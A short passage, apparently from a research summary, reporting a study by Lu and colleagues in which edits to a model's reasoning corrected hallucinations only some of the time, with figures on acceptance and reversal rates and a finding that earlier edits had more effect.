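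Lu and colleagues also edited the reasoning to test whether corrections would change the answer. The model accepted 71.83% of the edits, but the hallucination was reversed in only 22.5% of cases. Sometimes the model accepted the correction but then made another false claim. Earlier edits had more influence than later ones. This suggests correcting a false statement where it appears in the explanation and rerunning the steps that follow, rather than adding the correction at the end.
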